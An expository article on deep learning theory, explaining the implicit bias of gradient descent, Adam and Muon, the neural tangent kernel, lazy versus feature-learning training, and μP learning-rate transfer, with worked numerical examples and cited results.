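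In a diagonal linear network, f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, gradient flow can miss the smallest-norm solution. On the example (2, 1), the constraint is 2a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ ≥ 1. The smallest-norm solution has a₁ = b₁ = 0.71 and the other weights at zero, with a squared norm of 1. The point a₂ = b₂ = 1, with the other weights at zero, also satisfies the KKT conditions, but its squared norm is 2. Shifting a little weight to the first coordinate would reduce the norm, but gradient flow that starts with a₁ = b₁ = 0 keeps both at zero, as in the two-weight network.

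The example also shows that the margin is now a property of the parameters. The shortest parameter vector gives the linear function (1, 0), the same direction that coordinate descent finds, even though training uses ordinary gradient flow. Vardi reports that fully connected linear networks still reach the Euclidean max-margin direction at any depth, while diagonal ones tend towards sparse classifiers.

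Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to networks whose departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than their output. For instance, the network f = c(1 + a)x is the sum of acx, which has degree two in the weights a and c, and a skip term cx, which has degree one. The skip term drops out of the limiting margin problem.

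Their theorem covers gradient flow on the exponential loss. It applies once the loss falls below a threshold that depends on the size of the lower-degree terms. From then on, a normalised margin increases almost steadily, and the weights converge in direction to a KKT point. The norm of the weights grows only like (ln t)^(1/M), where M is the leading degree. With M = 2, the norm at time 10³ doesn't double until about time 10¹², so the skip term can matter for far longer than any practical training run.

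### Adam: batches, the stability constant and the schedule

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε). The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old values fade from the averages. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If the gradient g changes slowly and |g| is much larger than ε, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so Adam takes nearly the same step as sign descent.

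Zhang, Zou and Cao showed in 2024 that full-batch Adam on a linear classifier, with ε = 0 and a decaying learning rate, approaches the largest max-norm margin. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that this can change when Adam uses one example per step. Suppose a weight's gradients on two examples are 1 and −0.9. Full-batch Adam uses only their average, 0.05, and divides it by its magnitude, so the weight moves by the full learning rate at each step. Single-example Adam instead divides each gradient by the root of the average squared gradient, √v ≈ 0.95. The two steps mostly cancel, so over a pass through the data the weight moves about a twentieth as fast.

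Baek and colleagues then constructed datasets in which all entries of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Each example contributes equally to every coordinate of v, so dividing by √v scales every weight's update equally. They proved that single-example Adam converges on such data to the Euclidean max-margin direction, if the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably. Full-batch Adam still converges to the max-norm max-margin direction. For general data, they analysed an approximation for β₂ close to 1 and found that the norm defining the margin depends on the data.

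In an experiment with ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of one ended closer to the Euclidean solution than to the max-norm one, but reached neither. Unlike Adam, SGD keeps the Euclidean bias of gradient descent at any batch size. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, also keeps its max-norm bias with small batches if its averaging is slow enough.

The stability constant ε matters because the gradients go to zero along with the loss. Eventually √v falls far below ε, and the update becomes −η·m/ε, which is gradient descent with a large learning rate. Earlier analyses with a positive ε therefore found a Euclidean bias. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long the change takes.

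If we ignore the averaging and set ε = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001, each weight in the example (2, 1) moves by η|g|/(|g| + ε) per step. The two weights grow together for about 6,000 steps, until both are near 6 and the loss is about 10⁻⁸. After that the updates point along (2, 1), but the weight vector is already long, so its direction changes slowly. The ratio of the weights reaches 1.5, halfway between the two solutions, only after more than 10¹⁵ steps, when the loss is below 10⁻²¹.

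Fan and Szepesvári proved a similar separation for full-batch Adam with its moving averages, when the learning rate decays like t^(−a) with a between 1/3 and 1. The updates start to follow the gradient after a number of steps proportional to [ln(1/ε)]^(1/(1−a)). If the Euclidean and max-norm margins favour different directions, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed Euclidean margin larger than that of any max-norm solution grows as a power of 1/ε. When a = 1, the first number of steps becomes polynomial in 1/ε and the second becomes exponential.

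The tests used eight artificial datasets of 64 points in 128 dimensions. At ε = 10⁻¹¹, the updates differed from the rescaled gradient by only about 6 per cent, but 83 per cent of the gap in Euclidean margin between the two solutions remained. The late turn can improve or worsen test accuracy depending on the data, which links it to the delayed generalisation known as grokking.

The learning-rate schedule matters even with full batches and ε = 0. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends Adam's max-norm bias to deep networks, under the assumptions that the weights converge in direction and that the learning rate decays faster than t^(1/L − 1). For a three-layer network, the rate must decay faster than t^(−0.67), so the result does not cover a constant rate.

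In a second paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study slower learning-rate schedules. They show that for three layers, the max-norm bias persists when the learning rate decays at a rate between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17), provided the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries. If the learning rate decays more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant, the bias disappears.

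The cause is that the contribution of past gradients to v decays at a fixed rate. At β₂ = 0.999, √v can shrink by at most about 0.05 per cent per step. With slowly decaying or constant learning rates, v eventually consists mostly of contributions from early gradients, which decay at the same rate for every weight, so the ratios between the entries of v stop changing. From then on Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed rescaling of each weight, set by the early gradients. It favours a large margin in a weighted Euclidean norm, with a weighting that differs from run to run.

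Gronich and Vardi proved that no fixed norm can replace this description. They showed that in a deep linear network with one unit per layer, changing the initial weights can move the limiting direction continuously, even on a fixed dataset. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every nonconstant convex function of the weights, including every squared norm.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images, down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰. The fastest-decaying schedule gave the largest max-norm margin, while the constant and nearly constant ones gave small margins that kept falling. With standard initial weights and ε = 10⁻⁸, this ordering persisted until training ended, at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps.

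| Version of Adam | Margin it favours |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, full batch, ε = 0, decaying learning rate | Max norm |
| Linear classifier, one example per step, ε = 0, decaying learning rate | Depends on the data; Euclidean on some datasets |
| Linear classifier, full batch, small ε > 0, decaying learning rate | Max norm first, Euclidean much later |
| Homogeneous network with more than two layers, full batch, ε = 0, constant learning rate | Weighted Euclidean, different for each run |

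These theorems are compatible because each describes a different procedure or stage of training. The phrase "the implicit bias of Adam" is misleading because it suggests that the bias depends only on the update formula. A claim about this bias means little unless it specifies the batch size, the value of ε, the schedule and the length of training. An argument that replaces Adam with sign descent has to show that the two behave alike under the conditions of the run in question.

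### How Muon loses its spectral bias

In its ideal form, Muon keeps the singular vectors of a weight matrix's gradient and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Apart from momentum, this is steepest descent under the spectral norm (the largest singular value). Earlier work showed that ideal Muon favours a large spectral margin on linear classifiers, and Gronich and Vardi extended this to smooth homogeneous networks under the same kind of assumptions as for Adam.

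Finding the exact decomposition at every step takes a lot of computation, so the standard implementation instead divides the gradient G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and ε is 10⁻⁷. It then applies the polynomial 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ to the singular values five times, which pushes moderate values close to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable data this version converges to the Frobenius max-margin direction, as gradient descent does, if the learning rate is small enough.

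For a tiny singular value s, only the first term of the polynomial matters, and five applications multiply s by 3.4445⁵, or about 485. When the gradient G is much smaller than ε, the normalised matrix is roughly G/ε. Once ‖G‖ is far below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, five applications can no longer bring the normalised matrix's singular values near 1, and the update is proportional to G. Wu and colleagues show that from then on the accumulated difference from a run of gradient descent stays bounded. Because the weights grow without limit, the weights in both runs must end up pointing in the same direction.

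The test case is a matrix version of the (2, 1) example, with a single input whose diagonal entries are 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution keeps the ratio of 2 between the diagonal entries, while the spectral solution has a ratio of 1. With ε above zero, the trained classifier's ratio moved towards 2 over 500,000 updates, and did so earlier for larger ε.

Setting ε to zero does not restore the spectral solution, because five applications of the standard polynomial then give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller input entry receives the larger weight. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral margin by using a different polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, and applying it more times per step as training went on. Their schedule requires 35 applications at step 1,000 and 69 at step 1,000,000. The proofs cover only full-batch linear classification.

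### How far the theorems reach

Language-model pretraining is far from these conditions. A model is typically trained on most of its text about once, and the same context often allows several continuations, so the loss levels off well above zero. Training then does not drive the weights to grow indefinitely along one direction. Muon's change of bias, which requires gradients below about 10⁻¹⁰, is unlikely to occur in pretraining.

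Explanations of single updates apply to pretraining better than results about the limit of training do. Adam averages squared batch gradients whether or not the data are separable, so conflicting examples also slow a weight's movement in pretraining. This does not imply that the finished model maximises any margin.

Even on separable data, the limiting classifier can differ from the one reached when training stops. Vardi notes that if training of a diagonal network stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, initial weights that are large relative to that target favour a Euclidean solution over a sparse one, as they do with the squared loss.

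Norm-based accounts can also fail for the squared loss, which reaches its minimum at finite weights. Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 that for a single ReLU neuron, the example given earlier, gradient flow in general minimises no non-trivial function of the weights. Their result concerns gradient flow itself, so Adam's memory and random batches do not cause the failure. The result does not rule out descriptions that depend on the starting point or the path, or approximate ones such as the factor-of-two bound on the norm.

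Xie and Li (2024), as summarised by Gronich and Vardi, studied AdamW, a version of Adam with explicit weight decay. They showed that, for smooth models and losses, its limit points satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest absolute weight. The result holds even if the loss does not reach zero, but it applies only to the points that training approaches in the limit, and a single pass over the data may stop well short of them.

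## Very wide networks: frozen features and learned features

The margin theorems for nonlinear networks assume that training has already brought the loss close to zero. Around 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent reaches this point if the network is wide enough, even though the loss is not convex. The proofs work because the weights of a very wide network barely have to move. This also limits what the network can learn, because the features it computes from the input stay as they were at random initialisation. Whether the features stay fixed depends on how the output scales with width.

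### Small movements that add up

Take a two-layer network with n hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵣ aᵣσ(wᵣ·x),

where wᵣ holds the input weights of unit r, aᵣ is its output weight and σ is the activation function. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied this network with ReLU units. They drew the input weights from a Gaussian distribution, set each output weight to +1 or −1 at random, and in their main analysis trained only the input weights. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at ordinary size.

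Suppose training must change the output on some input by 1. If one unit's weights move by a small distance δ, the output changes by about δ/√n. If all n units' weights move this far in the direction that helps, the output changes by about √n·δ, so δ = 1/√n is enough. With 10,000 units, each unit's weights have to move by only about 0.01, which is small compared with their initial size.

Such small movements leave the network close to its linearisation,

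f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the initial parameters. For a smooth activation function, the error of this approximation comes from second-order terms. Each unit contributes about δ²/√n, which makes a total of about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 units. A ReLU is already linear except where it switches on or off. Only units whose input starts within about 1/√n of zero can switch, and their share of all units is also about 1/√n.

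Unlike a deep linear network, the linearised model is linear in its parameters but not in x. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) act as features of the input. The random initial weights fix these features, and training changes only the coefficient on each one.

### The equation for the training error

Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors on N training examples. Gradient flow then moves the parameters according to

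dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)∇f(xⱼ).

By the chain rule, the output on example i changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

d(f − y)/dt = −K(f − y), with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

Here f is the list of all N outputs and y is the list of their targets. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how strongly an error on example j changes the output on example i.

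This equation holds for a network of any width, but K usually changes as the parameters move. In the wide network above, K stays nearly constant. For ReLU units, Kᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of units active on both inputs. In the limit of infinite width, that share depends only on the angle between the inputs. For inputs of length 1, Kᵢⱼ is then 0.5 if they are identical, 0.17 if they are 60 degrees apart and zero if they are perpendicular.

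With a constant K, the error along each eigenvector of K shrinks independently as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Suppose that two very similar inputs give K diagonal entries of 5.05 and off-diagonal entries of 4.95. The eigenvalues are 10, for the average of the two errors, and 0.1, for their difference. At t = 1, the average error has shrunk to 0.005 per cent of its starting value, while the difference is still at 90 per cent. If the outputs start at zero and the targets are 1 and 0, the outputs at t = 1 are 0.55 and 0.45. The network has learned the average target, but its outputs for the two inputs barely differ. The difference between the errors does not fall to 1 per cent of its starting value until t = 46.

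With finite steps, this imbalance slows training. The learning rate must stay below 2/10, or the average error diverges. With η = 0.1, a single step removes the average error, but the difference needs 459 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its initial value. Unlike the modes of a deep linear network, neither component goes through a plateau, because each rate is constant from the start.

The equation also determines what the network predicts on new inputs. If the outputs start at zero, the final prediction is

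f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼK(x, xⱼ), with c = K⁻¹y.

Statisticians call this formula kernel regression. It sums a contribution from every training example, with coefficients that fit the training targets exactly. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a wide enough ReLU network, trained to convergence from a small initial output, makes nearly the same prediction as kernel regression on any given test input. The proof requires a width that grows polynomially with the number of examples and the inverse of K's smallest eigenvalue. In this limit the implicit bias is known exactly, because gradient descent on a linear model reaches the solution nearest to its starting point.

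### Zero training loss, at a price in width

If every eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number, the training error shrinks exponentially to zero. Du and colleagues proved that this happens in their network if no two inputs are parallel. Their argument has four steps.

1. With enough units, K at initialisation is close to its infinite-width limit, whose smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive.
2. As long as no unit moves further than a certain small distance, few units switch on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/2.
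3. As long as it stays above λ₀/2, the error shrinks exponentially. The gradients shrink with it, so the total distance that a unit travels has a finite bound, proportional to 1/√n.
4. If n is large enough, this bound is smaller than the distance allowed in step 2, so neither condition can fail first.

The proof only requires the weights to stay in a region where the network behaves like a linear model, so the loss doesn't have to be convex in the weights. Du and colleagues tested the parts of this argument on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random targets. As they increased the width, training converged faster, fewer units switched on or off, and the largest movement of any unit's weights shrank.

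The required widths are very large. In the theorem by Du and colleagues, the width grows like N⁶/λ₀⁴. For deep ReLU networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018) proved convergence at a width polynomial in the number of examples and layers, and *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gave N⁸L¹² for L hidden layers. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) reduced the requirement for two-layer networks to about N². According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead required the square root of the total number of parameters to exceed N. The table applies these formulas to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, omitting constants and logarithms.

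| Result | Requirement | For 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, two layers | N⁶/λ₀⁴ units, with λ₀ at most ½ | at least 10²⁹ units |
| *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, L hidden layers | N⁸L¹² units per layer, more if inputs are close together | 10³⁷ units, times L¹² |
| *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset*, two layers | N² units | 2.5 billion units |
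| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, two layers | N² parameters | 2.5 billion parameters |

Real networks train successfully at much smaller widths. Arora and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, and all but one of their architectures reached full training accuracy. The network that fitted random labels on the same images had only 1.65 million parameters. These cases do not contradict the theorems, which give sufficient widths, but an argument that needs billions of units cannot explain why a network with a thousand channels trains successfully.

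Some later results hold for much smaller networks but require other assumptions. Ji and Telgarsky proved that two-layer networks trained with the logistic loss converge at a width that grows only as a power of log N. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves convergence for the squared loss with only about log N units, but the inputs must have around N² dimensions, so that random examples are nearly perpendicular and hardly affect one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, which would be enough for about 55 examples.

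A network can also reach zero training loss with a random, untrained first layer. Training only the output weights is linear regression on random features, and *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* shows that N units are then enough if all the training inputs differ. A convergence theorem therefore does not establish that the hidden layer has learned anything useful.

Theorems about test error confirm the connection with kernels. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deep ReLU networks of polynomial width reach the optimal error rate known from classical kernel theory. Such networks therefore match a good kernel method, but the result does not show that they have any advantage over one.

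### Lazy training is a matter of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the weights stay still because of the scale of the output, although the theorems make width look like the cause. They called this behaviour lazy training and showed that almost any model can exhibit it.

A model with one weight shows why. Let the output be α(w² − 1), which is zero at the starting point w = 1, and let the target be 1. With α = 100, the exact solution is w = 1.00499 and the linearised model predicts 1.005, so the weight hardly moves and the linearisation is almost perfect. With α = 0.1, the exact solution is w = 3.3, but the linearised model predicts 6.

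Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion by comparing how quickly the loss falls with how quickly the model's derivative changes. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

κ = ‖f − y‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. In the one-weight example κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.005 for α = 100 and 5 for α = 0.1. In general, multiplying the output by α divides κ by α, if the initial output is zero. Experimenters can arrange this by subtracting the initial network's output from the prediction.

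For a two-layer network of width n whose output sum is multiplied by s(n), Chizat and colleagues bounded the average κ by roughly 1/√n + 1/(n·s(n)). With s(n) = 1/√n, both terms vanish as the width grows, so training becomes lazy. With s(n) = 1/n, the second term equals 1 at every width.

### The mean-field limit

With the factor 1/n, the output is an average over the units instead of a sum whose terms mostly cancel. Write u for all the parameters of one unit and φ(x; u) = aσ(w·x) for what that unit contributes. Then

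f(x) = (1/n) Σᵣ φ(x; uᵣ).

Each unit's gradient now carries a factor of 1/n, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n to keep the units moving at a fixed speed. Gradient flow then gives

duᵣ/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)∇φ(xⱼ; uᵣ).

The width no longer appears on the right-hand side, and the units influence one another only through the shared output f. It is therefore unnecessary to follow each of them separately. As n goes to infinity, a distribution ρ(u) describes how many units have which parameters, and the output becomes the integral of φ(x; u)ρ(u) over u. Since every unit follows the equation above, the distribution flows like a fluid:

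∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)∇φ(xⱼ; u)).

This is the mean-field limit, which three groups derived in 2018 for two-layer networks. The error equation with K still holds, but K is now an average over ρ and changes as the units move.

| | Factor 1/√n | Factor 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Movement per unit that changes the output by 1 | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| Size of the initial output | about 1 | about 1/√n |
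| NTK during training, at infinite width | constant | changes |

Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that gradient flow in the mean-field limit reaches a global optimum if the initial units are diverse enough. The result requires infinite width and, as Du and colleagues point out, is only formal for ReLU networks. The lazy limit gives explicit widths and convergence rates, but its features never change. The mean-field limit allows feature learning, but its equation for ρ is nonlinear and rarely has a closed-form solution. Later work extended the feature-learning limit to deep networks, where it led to the maximal update parameterisation (μP).

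### The same network in both regimes

Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which only the output scale changes. A student network with 200 ReLU units learned to imitate a teacher with three ReLU units on two-dimensional inputs. The student's output was α/n times the sum over its units.

With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and gathered around the three directions of the teacher's units. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. A factor of 1/√n corresponds to α = √200, or about 14, so 30 is above that value, on the lazy side, and 0.1 is far below it. Both students had the same width, so width alone cannot explain the difference.

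In the original version of the experiment, Chizat and colleagues used 20 student units and 15 training examples, and varied the size of the initial weights instead of the output factor. Because the network is homogeneous, larger initial weights also scale up its output and produce lazy training.

They then measured generalisation with 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, 50 student units and again three teacher units. The test loss increased with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Stopping each run at its best moment did not remove the difference, which rules out overfitting late in training as the cause. In a separate test, the test loss became high as they added units with the factor 1/√n, but stayed close to zero with 1/n.

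### Frozen features on real images

Researchers can use kernel regression to test an infinitely wide lazy network without training any network. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the NTK of convolutional networks and compared the kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of trained networks of the same design. They left out data augmentation, batch normalisation and weight decay to keep conditions the same for both methods. Half of the designs used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

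| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best trained network was about six points more accurate than the best kernel. With three layers, the kernels were more accurate, although the three-layer network without pooling never fit its training data. Depth helped the trained networks much more than the kernels. Without pooling, the networks' accuracy rose by almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while the kernels' accuracy varied by no more than two points. One would expect this if deeper networks gain from adapting their features, but the comparison does not isolate feature learning, because the trained networks also had finite width and took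 finite, noisy steps.

Changing only the output scale better isolates the effect of learning features. Chizat and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG with output scales from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy fell sharply as the scale increased, then levelled off. They also widened the network eightfold and compared ordinary training with lazy training at the largest scale, where every ReLU unit they checked was active on the same inputs as at the start. Accuracy was 89.7 per cent with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent.

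These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost by freezing the features, because the lazy networks did not fit their training data, reaching training accuracies of only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of K are far smaller than others, as in the example with 10 and 0.1. Solving the kernel equations exactly avoids this problem, which probably explains part of the gap between 61.7 per cent and the best kernel's 77.4 per cent. The best fixed-feature method in their comparison, which does not use the NTK, reached 84.2 per cent.

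Whether lazy training or feature learning works better depends on the architecture and the data. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), lazy training tended to outperform feature learning when fully connected networks learned from real data. A network can also change regime during training, and *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes such a change as an explanation of delayed generalisation.

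### Targets that depend on a few directions

The advantage of learned features is clearest in problems where most of the input is irrelevant. In a single-index model, the target depends on the input x only through its projection onto one unknown direction v, so y = g(v·x) for some function g. In a multi-index model, it depends on a few such projections. The teacher with three units is a multi-index model, because its output depends on only three directions of the 100-dimensional input.

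For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of examples a lazy network needs. The NTK, K, of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged. After training on N examples, the prediction is a linear combination of the N functions K(x, xⱼ), where xⱼ is the jth training input, so it lies in a space of at most N dimensions.

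With d = 100, the purely quadratic functions on the sphere (those uncorrelated with any constant or linear function) form a space of 5,049 dimensions, and the purely cubic ones form a space of 171,600. If the target is purely quadratic and v could be any direction, N functions chosen without knowledge of v can capture on average at most N/5,049 of the target's variance, which is about 20 per cent with 1,000 examples. For a purely cubic target, the limit with 1,000 examples is 0.6 per cent, and capturing 90 per cent would take more than 154,000 examples. In general, the number of examples required for a component of degree k grows like d^k.

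A network that can change its features can find v, which takes only 100 numbers to specify, and then fit a function of one variable, so it does not have to represent every possible direction in advance. Simon and colleagues report proofs that networks which learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on single- and multi-index models with Gaussian inputs. During training, the first-layer weights grow within the few relevant directions, just as the student's weights gathered around the teacher's.

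The number of examples the network needs depends on g, because the network has to find v by following the gradient. If g has a linear part, the first gradient pulls every unit along v, towards or away from it depending on the sign of the unit's output weight. If g is purely quadratic, the pull on a unit is proportional to the overlap between its current weights and v. For random weights in 100 dimensions, this overlap is typically about 0.1, so the pull is weaker and easily lost among the random errors of a small sample. Counting the unknowns in v therefore underestimates the number of examples required.

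The counting argument also shows why the gap can be many thousands of examples in theory but only six points on CIFAR-10. Images are not spread evenly over all directions, and a convolutional network's kernel weights some directions more than others because the network's design reflects that neighbouring pixels are related. Both make learning with the kernel easier than in the worst case.

### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

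Every real network has finite width, so theories of infinite networks are useful only if finite networks resemble infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. Under it, a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite model, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Width and depth correspond to the fineness of the grid. Networks would then usually perform worse because they are finite, and practitioners would accept this because smaller networks cost less to train and run.

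The mean-field limit treats a network with n units as a random sample of n points from the distribution ρ, so the network's initial output differs from that of the infinite network by about 1/√n. Going from 100 units to 10,000 makes this error ten times smaller. The two networks may still drift apart during training, because small differences grow exponentially near a saddle, as weak modes do in deep linear networks. A small sampling error can therefore change when a finite network escapes the saddle and which feature it learns first.

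*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) starts from the infinite-width limit in which features are frozen and adds corrections in powers of 1/n, where the width n is large but finite. In that approach, feature learning is an effect of finite width. The mean-field limit shows that infinitely wide networks can also learn features, which Simon and colleagues describe as widely accepted by 2026.

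On CIFAR-10, trained finite networks did better than infinite ones, and Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits. That would count against the hypothesis, but their infinite networks were lazy, so the benefit may come from feature learning, which is also possible in an infinite network with a different output scale. Another of their experiments, which compared finite and infinite models with frozen features, is consistent with the hypothesis. Approximate kernels built from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels were less accurate than the exact, infinite-width kernel, by about five points on the task of telling aeroplanes from cars.

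According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if finite size gave a general benefit that nothing else can provide. A single case in which a narrow network beats a wide one would not be enough, since the wide network might only need a different output scale, learning rate or amount of weight decay. Defenders of the hypothesis can always propose another such adjustment, which makes it hard to refute in practice. A convincing counterexample would have to come with an explanation of why no adjustment could work.

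The hypothesis is also not yet precise, because there may be more than one infinite limit. In deep residual networks, scaling each layer's contribution by 1/depth makes signals change smoothly from layer to layer, while scaling by 1/√depth makes them wander randomly. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in these two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions, and that it is unclear which limit matters more. In networks without residual connections, the outcome can depend on the ratio of width to depth even when both are very large.

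An infinitely large model can fit every example in a fixed dataset, so this limit cannot describe how performance varies with model size when developers increase data and parameters together. Describing that requires a limit in which both grow at a fixed ratio. Different stages of training may also need different limits. There is recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models stays close to a linearised model, although frozen features cannot account for what the same models learned in pretraining.

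## Predicting the learning rate of a large language model

Infinite-width theory has produced one widely used practical result, a rule for choosing a large model's learning rate from experiments on a small one. Developers can try twenty learning rates on a small model and keep the best, but a large language model costs too much to train repeatedly, so they have to choose its learning rate in advance.

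The best learning rate for a small model often fails on a larger one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192, with standard weight initialisation. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this range, and the narrowest network's best value performed very badly on the widest. The best learning rate for transformers trained with Adam also shifted with width. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) is meant to remove this shift.

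### Why wider layers need smaller steps

A unit in a hidden layer receives n inputs xᵢ, each of size about 1, and computes the sum Σ wᵢxᵢ. The size of a sum of n similar-sized terms with random signs grows roughly in proportion to √n, so random initial weights of typical size 1/√n keep the size of this sum at about 1, whatever the width n.

The first update is different because it depends on the inputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for wᵢ is δxᵢ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's sum. Adam moves each weight by about η against the sign of its gradient. On a single example, the sum therefore changes by

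−η·sign(δ)·Σ|xᵢ|.

All n terms now have the same sign, so the change grows like ηn. To keep the change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n, which is the μP rule for hidden layers under Adam.

| Width | Learning rate | Initial sum | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0032 | about 1 | about 0.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.0032 | about 1 | about 26 |
| 8,192 | 0.0001 | about 1 | about 0.8 |

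The rule applies only to layers whose number of inputs grows with width. The input layer of a language model looks up a list of n numbers for each token, and one step changes each number by about η at any width. If developers divided the learning rate of the whole network by 32, these token embeddings would hardly learn. In the limit of infinite width, a single learning rate proportional to 1/n freezes the features. μP therefore sets the initial weights and learning rate separately for each type of layer.

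| Layer | Typical initial weight | Learning rate under Adam | Learning rate under SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | independent of n | constant | proportional to n |
| Hidden | 1/√n | proportional to 1/n | constant |
| Output | 1/n | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

Under SGD, the hidden layers need no correction because the output weights start at size 1/n, which shrinks the gradients reaching those layers by the same factor. Transformers also need a change to the attention score, the dot product of a query and a key with d entries each. The standard formula divides the score by √d, which suits random vectors. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d, and μP divides by d instead.

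μP doesn't calculate the best learning rate. It only expresses the learning rate in units in which the best value should stop changing as the network gets wider. Suppose the goal is to give c(x₁ + … + xₙ), a scaled sum of random numbers of size 1, a typical size of 2. The best c is 0.2 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 10,000, but c√n is 2 in both cases. Someone who tunes c√n on the small problem can reuse the answer on the large one.

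### A 40-million-parameter stand-in for GPT-3

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They chose its hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by random search on a proxy model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters. The search used 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with OpenAI's original settings. It performed comparably to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters across a range of tests.

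The better settings may not account for the whole improvement. By mistake, the new run with the original settings used a different form of attention. The transferred model also used 32-bit arithmetic, because training kept diverging at lower precision, while the models it was compared with used 16-bit.

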